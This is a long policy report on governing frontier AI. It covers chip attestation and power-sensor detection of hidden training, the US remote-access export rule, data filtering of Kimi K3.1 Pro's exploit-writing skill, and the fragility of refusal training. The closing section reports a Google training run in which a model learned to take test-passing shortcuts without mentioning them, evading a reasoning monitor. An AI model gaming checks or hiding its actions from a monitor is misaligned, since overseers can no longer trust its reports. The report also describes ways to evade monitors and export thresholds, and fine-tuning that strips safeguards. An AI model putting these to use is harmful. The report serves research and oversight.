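Baker and colleagues describe a similar scheme that uses security features inside the AI chip and needs no separate guarantee processor. The chip would sign a workload certificate confirming how it produced a result. A certificate might state that a model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model produced a piece of text. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

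The owner would declare whether a job was training or inference and where in memory the weights and data would be. Trusted system software would then check the declaration against what the chip did. The software could not rely on the job's apparent output, because an owner could hide newly trained weights inside a file that looked harmless.

The software would look for signs of training instead. Training creates a distinctive pattern of data movement because the chips repeatedly work out how each weight should change, combine their results and update the weights, whereas inference leaves the weights fixed. The same software could also run a safety test on the model and certify the score, a process Baker and colleagues call a hardware-backed evaluation.

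An owner could still delete an incriminating certificate. To guard against this, the chip could keep a count of its certificates and prevent the owner from altering that count. Another safeguard is compute accounting, which compares the work recorded on the certificates with the total that the owner's chips could have done.

For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the certificates account for 7.1 million, then 100,000 are missing. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the owner could hide about 1.4 × 10²³ operations in the missing hours, or 1.4% of a training run of 10²⁵. Hiding the whole run would take nearly six years of such gaps. But the verifier can do this calculation only by knowing how many chips the owner has, which depends on the kind of records that the Chip Security Act is meant to improve.

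### Telling training from inference with a sensor

A sensor outside the chip can also detect training, without relying on the chip's own security. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight-update step was particularly recognisable in their power measurements. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, each time testing a detector on a disguise it had not encountered before. The detector caught at least 99% of the training runs for three of the four disguises.

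Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that a chip drew during permitted work and had a monitor flag anything unlike it, rather than teaching a detector to recognise training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training in his recordings, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds.

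The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 monitored chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, too many to investigate one by one. Kimpson also found that if the chip's owner secretly trains a model during the reference recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and miss it later without any warning sign. Someone other than the owner would therefore have to supervise the recording.

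Software can collect similar evidence from the measurements that chips already report. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses data from 93 training jobs, 59 of which the researchers had disguised as something else. This method needs no new equipment, but the data come from the machine under suspicion. Neither method identifies the model or its purpose.

### What exists and what needs research

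Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. The table gives the verdicts most relevant here.

| Verdict | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspections; cloud providers' usage records; recognising training when the operator cooperates |
| Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Recognising training when the operator tries to disguise it; remote attestation based on commercial hardware |
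| Needs research | Attestation of whole workloads; flexHEG; counting operations on the chip; attestation that can withstand a hostile state |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties give cryptographic approval |

These verdicts are now somewhat too pessimistic about detection. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested whether classifiers could recognise disguised training, but both Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson have since done so. The verdict on flexHEG still seems right. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If development had started in April 2026, the controls would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

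In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari used a similar scale to rate 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, such as monitoring requests. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None was rated adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

### Objections and replies

The most serious technical objection is that an owner can tamper with a chip in private. Researchers have published physical attacks on trusted execution environments from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. Baker and colleagues add that chip makers have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security and often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture.

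Petrie and colleagues rely on the sealed enclosure to prevent tampering, though they concede that early versions may be less secure. Ansari argues that protection need not be perfect, but defeating it should cost a company more than complying, and a state that attacks its own chips should leave traces for inspectors. Even a state would struggle to alter thousands of chips one at a time.

This is a good reply when the property concerns a large training run, which needs thousands of chips. It is weaker when the property is secrecy because, as Schnabl and colleagues point out, a single broken environment can leak the model or the test. Ansari also thinks states pose a more serious threat by planting a flaw at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run, than by attacking individual chips. The flexHEG proposal would address that risk by publishing the design and taking sample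 chips apart to check them against it.

Older chips present another problem. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They suggest fitting existing machines with external sensors and devices that record network traffic. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version of flexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Neither approach covers chips the verifier doesn't know about. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) supports hardware controls but lists older hardware among the main obstacles to introducing them, alongside large-scale attestation and protecting civil liberties.

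Companies and governments also want to keep their work secret. The proposers reply that the hardware can check the details itself and release only a conclusion, as in the example of the receipts. This works for rules precise enough for a machine to apply, such as "fewer than 10²⁵ operations", but not for a claim like "safe". For vaguer claims, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting an inspector examine the detailed records in a controlled room, which would protect the owner's secrets less well. Confidential computing, which protects secrets, can also obstruct verification because it encrypts some of the traffic that an external recording device would need to read.

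The political objection is that whoever holds the keys for rules or licences could abuse them. A government could shut down a rival's data centres or a critic's business by withholding licences. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge "significant potential for abuse" and propose several protections. Several major states would have to approve each rule. A basic set of permitted uses would remain available even if a licence expired. States could also use flexHEG for verification alone, which Petrie and colleagues say would give them no new coercive power.

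Verification alone is the most convincing of these protections, because the others depend on states agreeing to limit themselves and keeping that agreement. The original concept for flexHEG included rules to prevent abusive updates, but Petrie and colleagues now think such rules are probably infeasible, at least in early versions.

They also state that a chip cannot detect what people will do with its results. If someone uses a model to search a computer system for weaknesses, the computation may be identical whether they plan to repair or exploit them. This fits the end-to-end argument. A chip can check declared work because the declaration defines a breach in terms of hashes and operations that the hardware can measure.

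### Answers for the chip layer

1. **What can the firm see?** Nvidia's attestation can confirm that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. With a trusted execution environment and a cooperative owner, a verifier can also confirm which model is running.
2. **What can it do?** Nvidia can revoke a chip's certificate, which ends others' trust in its reports but does not stop the chip. A trusted execution environment can refuse to load the wrong model. Blocking forbidden work on every chip would require something like flexHEG.
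3. **How easily can someone bypass it?** An owner can switch attestation off or use undeclared chips. Forging a report is harder and requires breaking the hardware's security or obtaining its keys.
4. **Who else must cooperate?** Owners must enable attestation and declare their work, auditors must supply meaningful tests, and governments must keep track of who has the chips.

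## Limiting who can rent computing power: the US remote access rule

The third property is that a customer barred from buying advanced chips cannot rent the same computing power instead. A chip can sit in an approved data centre in Singapore, respond to every ping and run genuine firmware while it runs a Beijing company's code all day. The company doesn't need to own or import the chip, because it can send its code and data and receive the results over the internet.

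Since 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, "wherever located", that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule's success in limiting these rentals depends on what cloud providers know about their customers, and on whether anyone can add up what one customer rents from several providers.

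### The gap between buying and renting

In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power through a cloud was not subject to US export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese firm that needed a licence to buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia without a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the new rule considerably narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

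Chinese developers used the gap to legally rent Nvidia chips abroad. In August 2026 a US agency was mapping how they did this, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

BIS closed the gap by requiring anyone who exports the chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country to consider who will use the computing power.

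### What triggers a licence

A seller of advanced chips needs a licence under the new control if all of these are true:

1. The chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of chip speed, to customers of the kind described in step 2.
2. Those customers have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent company has its headquarters, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Iran and North Korea.
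3. The seller has "knowledge" of this.

Under US export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking questions, but it has a better defence if it asks and receives a convincing false answer.

Under the ultimate-parent test, a company in Shenzhen cannot evade the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, because the subsidiary counts as Chinese. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre cannot avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows will serve the Shenzhen company.

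Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, explains that a data centre owner would need a licence if, for example, it installed chips for Japanese firms and later switched them to Chinese firms above the threshold. This applies even if the owner bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The rule also still covers chips that have been built into a foreign-made server.

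Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which would cut them off from new chips but would not disable the chips they already have.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because, it says, they do not pose the same threat to national security.

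### The threshold in chips

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits in the numbers it works on). Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Since 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758, the limit allows at most 757 H100s.

Newer chips reach the limit sooner. For a chip that can work at several bit lengths, the export rules use the one that gives the highest TPP. The table uses Nvidia's approximate published speeds.

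| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 16 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 222 |

The B300 has a higher TPP than the B200 because it is faster at 4-bit work, which developers use mainly to run finished models. At 16 bits, a common choice for training, the two chips are about equally fast. A customer at the limit would therefore have a third less 16-bit computing power with B300s than with B200s.

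A developer could still train a large model within the limit, but slowly. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example of hidden training, 757 H100s would need about 382 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. Five times as many chips would need about 11 weeks, if coordinating them took no extra time.

The developer might try to get those chips by splitting the job across sites. The rule counts "linked data centres" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose one provider rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s at one site, 400 at another and 300 at a third. If the sites are linked, the total is about 19 million TPP and the provider's supplier needs a licence. If they are not, the largest site provides only 7.9 million and the supplier needs no licence.

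The customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated providers. Each provider would see about 11.1 million TPP of the customer's total of 55.4 million. Training one model across all five would require constant communication between the sites, which would slow the work and might make the sites count as linked. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, because each site can hold a complete copy and answer a share of the requests. The threshold therefore hinders training more than large-scale use, although BIS wants to limit both.

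It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) says it applies to computing power provided to "a company", whereas Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If it applies to each company, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms without a licence. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up capacity key issues for industry to raise with BIS. It also suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

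### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

Two years before the rule, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that regulators should use cloud providers as intermediaries. Providers would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify customers' activities and act against those who break the rules. The paper argued that providers could learn how much computing a job used, and what type of job it was, largely from information they already held and without reading the customer's data.

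The remote access rule depends mainly on how much computing power a customer rents. A provider knows this exactly from its usage records, and it also has the customer's name and payment details. It usually doesn't know the purpose of the work, the data or which model the customer is training. It doesn't need to know these things for the basic licence test, because a breach depends on who the customer is and how much it rents.

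It is harder for a provider to establish who is using its computing power than how much they are using. A company in Singapore may have local directors and a local bank account but pass all its computing power to a firm in Shenzhen. The provider's contract is with the Singapore company, so it may not know about the firm in Shenzhen. Under the rule, data centres and chip exporters must investigate direct and indirect ownership and control. A company register may list a parent company but not a private agreement to share a password.

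Network traffic is weak evidence of where a customer is. A customer in Shanghai can connect through a relay in Singapore, so the provider sees only a Singapore address. The relay makes the connection slightly slower, which hardly matters for a training run that lasts weeks.

Providers may also be dishonest, and a provider's customer records are of little use if it is part of the evasion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes US scrutiny of Megaspeed, a company with reported deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

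Researchers have made more progress on identifying the type of job. A provider has an advantage over a foreign inspector because it owns the machines and can install sensors like those that Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson tested. These sensors classify computations but can't be used to identify a customer's nationality, since a Chinese firm's training run draws power in the same way as a Canadian firm's. They are therefore more relevant to the exemption.

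### Verifying the exemption for recommender systems

A provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is doing with the chips, and it may not be able to tell from who the customer is. ByteDance, for example, runs TikTok's recommender system and also develops large language models. Both can use the same Nvidia chips, and a customer could switch between them overnight.

A provider could begin by asking customers to declare what they will use the chips for and comparing their answers with its own measurements. A recommender serving shoppers handles a continuous stream of small requests, which typically rises and falls with the time of day. A large training run keeps its chips busy around the clock and sends far more data between them than to the outside world. The comparison could expose a customer who declared a shopping service but spent three months training a language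 model.

Monitoring would be less reliable for a customer who runs a mix of workloads. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for a recommender and diverts 8% of them to a language model, those 800 chips are enough to exceed the threshold. A monitor that measured only the cluster's total power or traffic could easily miss them, so the provider would have to watch individual chips or small groups. Recommenders also need training, and some recent ones have much the same design as language models, so a sensor that correctly detects training would not show which kind of model the customer was training.

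Attestation could give the provider firmer evidence of what a customer is running. The customer could run its recommender in a trusted execution environment, and an auditor who had inspected the code could confirm that its hash matched that of the code running there. Someone would need to inspect the code again after each update, and the auditor would have to decide when a system that recommends products and chats about them stops being a recommender. The provider would still have to make sure that none of the customer's other chips were running something else.

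### Nvidia's customer lists

No single provider can see that a customer is also renting 700 chips from each of the provider's competitors. Nvidia may be able to, because most of those competitors need its chips. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), The Information reported in late November that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to name their customers and state how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

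If the report is right, Nvidia could compare the neoclouds' customer lists and find a name that appears on five of them. This would extend its accountability horizon by one step, from the neocloud to the neocloud's customer. Comparing the lists would not reveal that five different names were fronts for the same firm, and it would depend on neoclouds reporting honestly and updating the lists when customers change.

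Nvidia had already been restricting its sales. In July it more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy AI chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia builds a white list*). In early November it was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

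A percentage cap is a poor substitute for the rule's threshold. A neocloud with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese firms under Nvidia's cap, about 65 times the number the threshold allows. A neocloud with 1,000 H100s could rent 490 to them and stay within both limits.

Some sellers have since gone much further. They told neoclouds they would supply no Nvidia chips if the neoclouds rented any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report described in Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026). CNBC relied on two unnamed people. A total ban is easier for a seller to check than a threshold, since a single Chinese customer shows a breach. But it also shuts out customers that the rule allows, including small renters and shops that need recommender systems.

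Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. These changes suggest that the rule is discouraging open rentals, but they don't show how much demand has moved to front companies, which would look like ordinary new customers.

Nvidia also has a financial reason not to look too closely. Faisal cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year.

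### Hijacked computing power

Customer checks assume that the person using an account is its owner. In September 2026 Google reported that hackers were running AI in clouds they had breached. A provider that checks who owns such an account will find the victim, which may be a legitimate American company. Neither the seller nor the provider knows who the real user is, so the licence requirement offers little protection.

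A hacker can take only a limited amount of computing power from one victim before the victim notices the rental bill. At the B300 rental price of $7.19 an hour that Faisal reports, 222 chips would cost about $1.15 million for a 30-day month, which most victims would notice. Eight chips would cost about $41,000 and might escape attention for longer at a large company. A hacker would need to take eight chips from each of 28 victims to exceed the threshold. Chips scattered across that many victims would be hard to use for training a large model, but they could run many copies of an already trained one.

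The useful controls against hijacked cloud accounts are ordinary security measures, such as stronger log-ins, spending limits and alerts when an account suddenly starts using AI chips. The provider can stop the theft by suspending the account, and the victim is usually glad to help. Hackers can also steal access to models that a cloud provider hosts, which the later case on Amazon Bedrock covers.

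### Objections to the rule

One legal objection is that the rule could be unfair to firms that relied on the old position. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". A provider that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2025 could point to an official opinion that cloud computing was outside the export rules. This is a good argument against punishing past rentals, but not against requiring licences for new ones.

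Others object to how the government made the rule. BIS issued it as an "interim final rule", which took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, but an earlier comment period could have helped settle how the threshold works before firms had to comply. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

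A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Firms with US headquarters are exempt if the supplier files reports. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing these countries. It also questions whether new licences will achieve more than better enforcing the existing ones. But licences let BIS ask about a data centre's customers before the chips arrive, while it can still refuse the export.

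After that, BIS needs help abroad. It has threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. According to EconoTimes, Singapore's government responded that it does not condone using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws, and that it was consulting the affected firms. China has threatened countermeasures, so a Chinese parent company is unlikely to help a foreign investigator trace its subsidiaries.

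### Answers for the cloud layer

1. **What can the firm see?** A cloud provider knows exactly how much computing power each account rents and usually who pays for it. It may not know who ultimately controls the customer, and it can only partly check whether the work is a recommender system.
2. **What can it do?** It can refuse a customer or cut one off at once. Chip sellers can withhold new chips from a provider but cannot stop the ones it already has.
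3. **How easily can someone bypass it?** Using a front company or splitting an order among unconnected providers is fairly easy. Combining the pieces for one large training run is harder.
4. **Who else must cooperate?** Customers must disclose their owners, Nvidia or BIS must compare records across providers, and foreign governments must help to investigate false ones.

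## Changing what a model can or will do: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Controls on chips and rentals become much less effective once someone publishes a trained model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The developer can't control downloaded copies, so it has to build any limit on the model's help with cyberattacks into the weights before releasing them.

The developer can try to keep the model from acquiring the skill, usually by removing the relevant material from its training data (data filtering), or it can train the model to refuse to use a skill it has. Refusal training is a kind of alignment training, which shapes what a model is disposed to do rather than what it is able to do. The Chinese developer Moonshot used data filtering on its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro and published a measurement of the effect.

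### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro on its own services on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of its predecessor, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot trained K3 further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

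During this further training, the model steadily improved at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it this. According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot attributes the improvement to some security material in the general data for the middle stage of training and to some reinforcement-learning tasks that involved security. Moonshot removed both from the training for the public release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

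Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Reuters (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

### What the hacking test measures

Moonshot tests whether the model can write exploits, which are working programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, or flaw, in software. The tasks use recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, such as the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most servers), with the software's usual defences switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It solves a task if, within three attempts, it achieves arbitrary code execution, meaning that it can make the target run any command.

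The table gives Moonshot's results, including one for a rival open model, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Filtering out the security material doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released version still improved on K3 by 47.7 percentage points, about five-sixths of the 57.2-point gain made by the version with the security material.

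An attacker can also try more than three times. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, a score of 81% in three attempts would mean a 43% chance of success per attempt, compared with 54% for the unfiltered version. With two more attempts, the released model would reach about 94%, above the unfiltered version's three-attempt score. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so catching up would probably take more than two extra attempts, but an attacker with the model on their own machines can leave it running overnight.

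The test behind the 81% score gives the model a hint and starts from flaws that somebody has already found, so the score does not mean that K3.1 Pro could break into four out of five computer systems. Harder tests exist. In July, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, tested K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of them, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. K3 did achieve it on a third of Moonshot's tasks, so those tasks are presumably easier.

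K3 was already capable of some real attacks, though. The same assessment tested it on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. K3 completed the attack in one of ten tries. The network had no active defenders, so the result is evidence about what K3 could do to small, poorly protected organisations, not to well-defended ones such as banks.

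### A limit that moves with the frontier

Moonshot seems to have succeeded by its own standard. The unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test, but the released version does not. According to Maier, Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier notes that outsiders cannot check this comparison because it was made on an internal test.

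The standard is relative, however, and closed models keep improving. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A developer that promised only to stay behind the frontier could keep that promise and still publish a model next year that is as good at hacking as today's best closed models.

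Moonshot correctly argues in its defence that hacking skill has honest uses. Open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody has reviewed for years. Filtering makes the model less useful for this work, because a hospital's security team that downloads a filtered K3.1 Pro gets the same weakened model as a criminal.

### Filtering from the start: *Deep Ignorance*

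Moonshot began filtering training data only after K3's pretraining, so K3.1 Pro inherited whatever knowledge K3 had already acquired. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when they learn from trillions of words of general text. A better test of data filtering would start with the pretraining data.

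O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran such a test on knowledge related to biological weapons. They used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous facts, such as questions about how viruses mutate. The experiment worked as follows:

1. They had a language model draw up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on risky areas of biology.
2. They searched the training data for these terms. More than 91% of the documents passed. The rest contained at least two of the terms.
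3. In the strict version they removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, for the last stage of training, a classifier read the flagged documents and returned those it judged harmless.
4. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data, and one on unfiltered data for comparison.
5. They attacked the finished models in several ways, including fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed.

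On the standard multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, and their general knowledge was unaffected. Even with the classifier, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

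The fine-tuning attack used up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and about 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as well as models protected by the best earlier methods, which developers apply after training. One of these methods is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text with no biology in it quickly undid circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models.

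This is probably because methods applied after training mostly hide knowledge that remains in the weights, so a little fine-tuning brings it back. If the model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it.

Teaching it takes little computing power. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost less than $250 even at the rental price of the newer B300. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the text to be harder to obtain. The stand-in data and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

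### Supplying the missing knowledge

Filtering failed against a simpler attack. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one, as a search tool might. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason. Circuit breaking blocked this attack, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

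This limit matters especially for hacking. Attackers mostly use models as agents with access to the internet, where descriptions of known vulnerabilities are easy to find. Moonshot's own test gives the model the source code and a hint. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search is enough to find the information, a person could do it without the model, so the model's help is less valuable. This argument is more persuasive for isolated facts than for hacking, where much of the agent's value is the hours of work it does after reading the description.

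The models tested were also small and much weaker than the best open models of the same size. Answering quiz questions about biology is also very different from building a weapon.

### Later work on filtering

Studies in 2026 have strengthened the case for filtering early. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. If a footballer's biography includes one sentence about treating a torn ligament, their filter removes that sentence and keeps the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology.

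The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models than on smaller ones, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are larger still. The filtered model scored at around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

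Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by adjusting a one-billion-weight model at intervals during pretraining to make it worse at predicting medical text. Matching an unfiltered model then took an attacker more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. *Evo 2*, which works on DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms.

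*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives this example and points out that nobody had tested how well such filtering resists fine-tuning in biological models.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

Filtering does not work for everything. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise facts, such as a laboratory procedure, because such facts come from a small set of documents. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to go along with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any text.

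Hacking skill fits neither description well. Some of it is knowledge of particular techniques, but much of the rest is general programming skill, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out how a program uses memory and testing until something works. Moonshot's result is what we would expect if a model learns most of what an exploit requires from ordinary coding tasks. Removing those tasks too would probably reduce the hacking score much further, but it would ruin a model that Moonshot sells mainly for its coding ability.

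Filtering security material from the start of pretraining might achieve more than Moonshot's late removal did. The experiments on medicine and biology can't settle this, because they cover different subjects and K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the largest model they tested.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training leaves the skill in place, so outsiders can easily recover it. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Of the two approaches, only filtering the pretraining data offers much resistance to someone who has the weights and wants to change them.

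Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally, even when the data is harmless and commonly used. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They add that one person who removes a model's safeguards can share the altered copy with everyone else, and that a developer who later fixes a flaw depends on users to install the new version.

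K3's size gives some protection. Even at four bits per weight, its weights fill 1.4 terabytes, about ten times the memory of an H200, and fine-tuning needs considerably more memory. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Hardware that blocks altered weights from running, like the prototype in the attestation case, would stop only operators who had agreed to use it.

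K3 had little protection to remove. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks when testers asked.

### How far alignment training carries over

A refusal also has to work in situations the developer didn't train for. Nobody can write an example for every request, so alignment training is useful only as far as the model generalises from the examples it has seen.

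*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes an encouraging case. Anthropic's researchers trained an older Claude model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, then tested it on fictional dilemmas in which the model itself could misbehave. Its rate of misbehaviour on one such test fell to about zero, although advising a person is quite different from facing the temptation oneself. It also helped to train on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well.

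Training directly on cases that resembled the test was less useful, because it improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. A developer who saw only the test score would have thought the training had worked.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey gave a less hopeful general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over a long way. For a property like "declines to help with cyberattacks", good behaviour in a chat window is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave when it works for hours as an agent, where an attack may arrive as a series of ordinary-looking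 coding tasks.

### Training that blinds a monitor

Since alignment training is unreliable, developers and their customers also monitor what models do. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can check this text for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes how training can make the written reasoning less reliable as evidence.

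The problem arose in a training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts. A shortcut is a way to earn a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the checks but doesn't do what was asked. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model could then avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, whether or not it took one.

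Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone relying on the written reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and a monitor that depended on the model's own account would have missed these.

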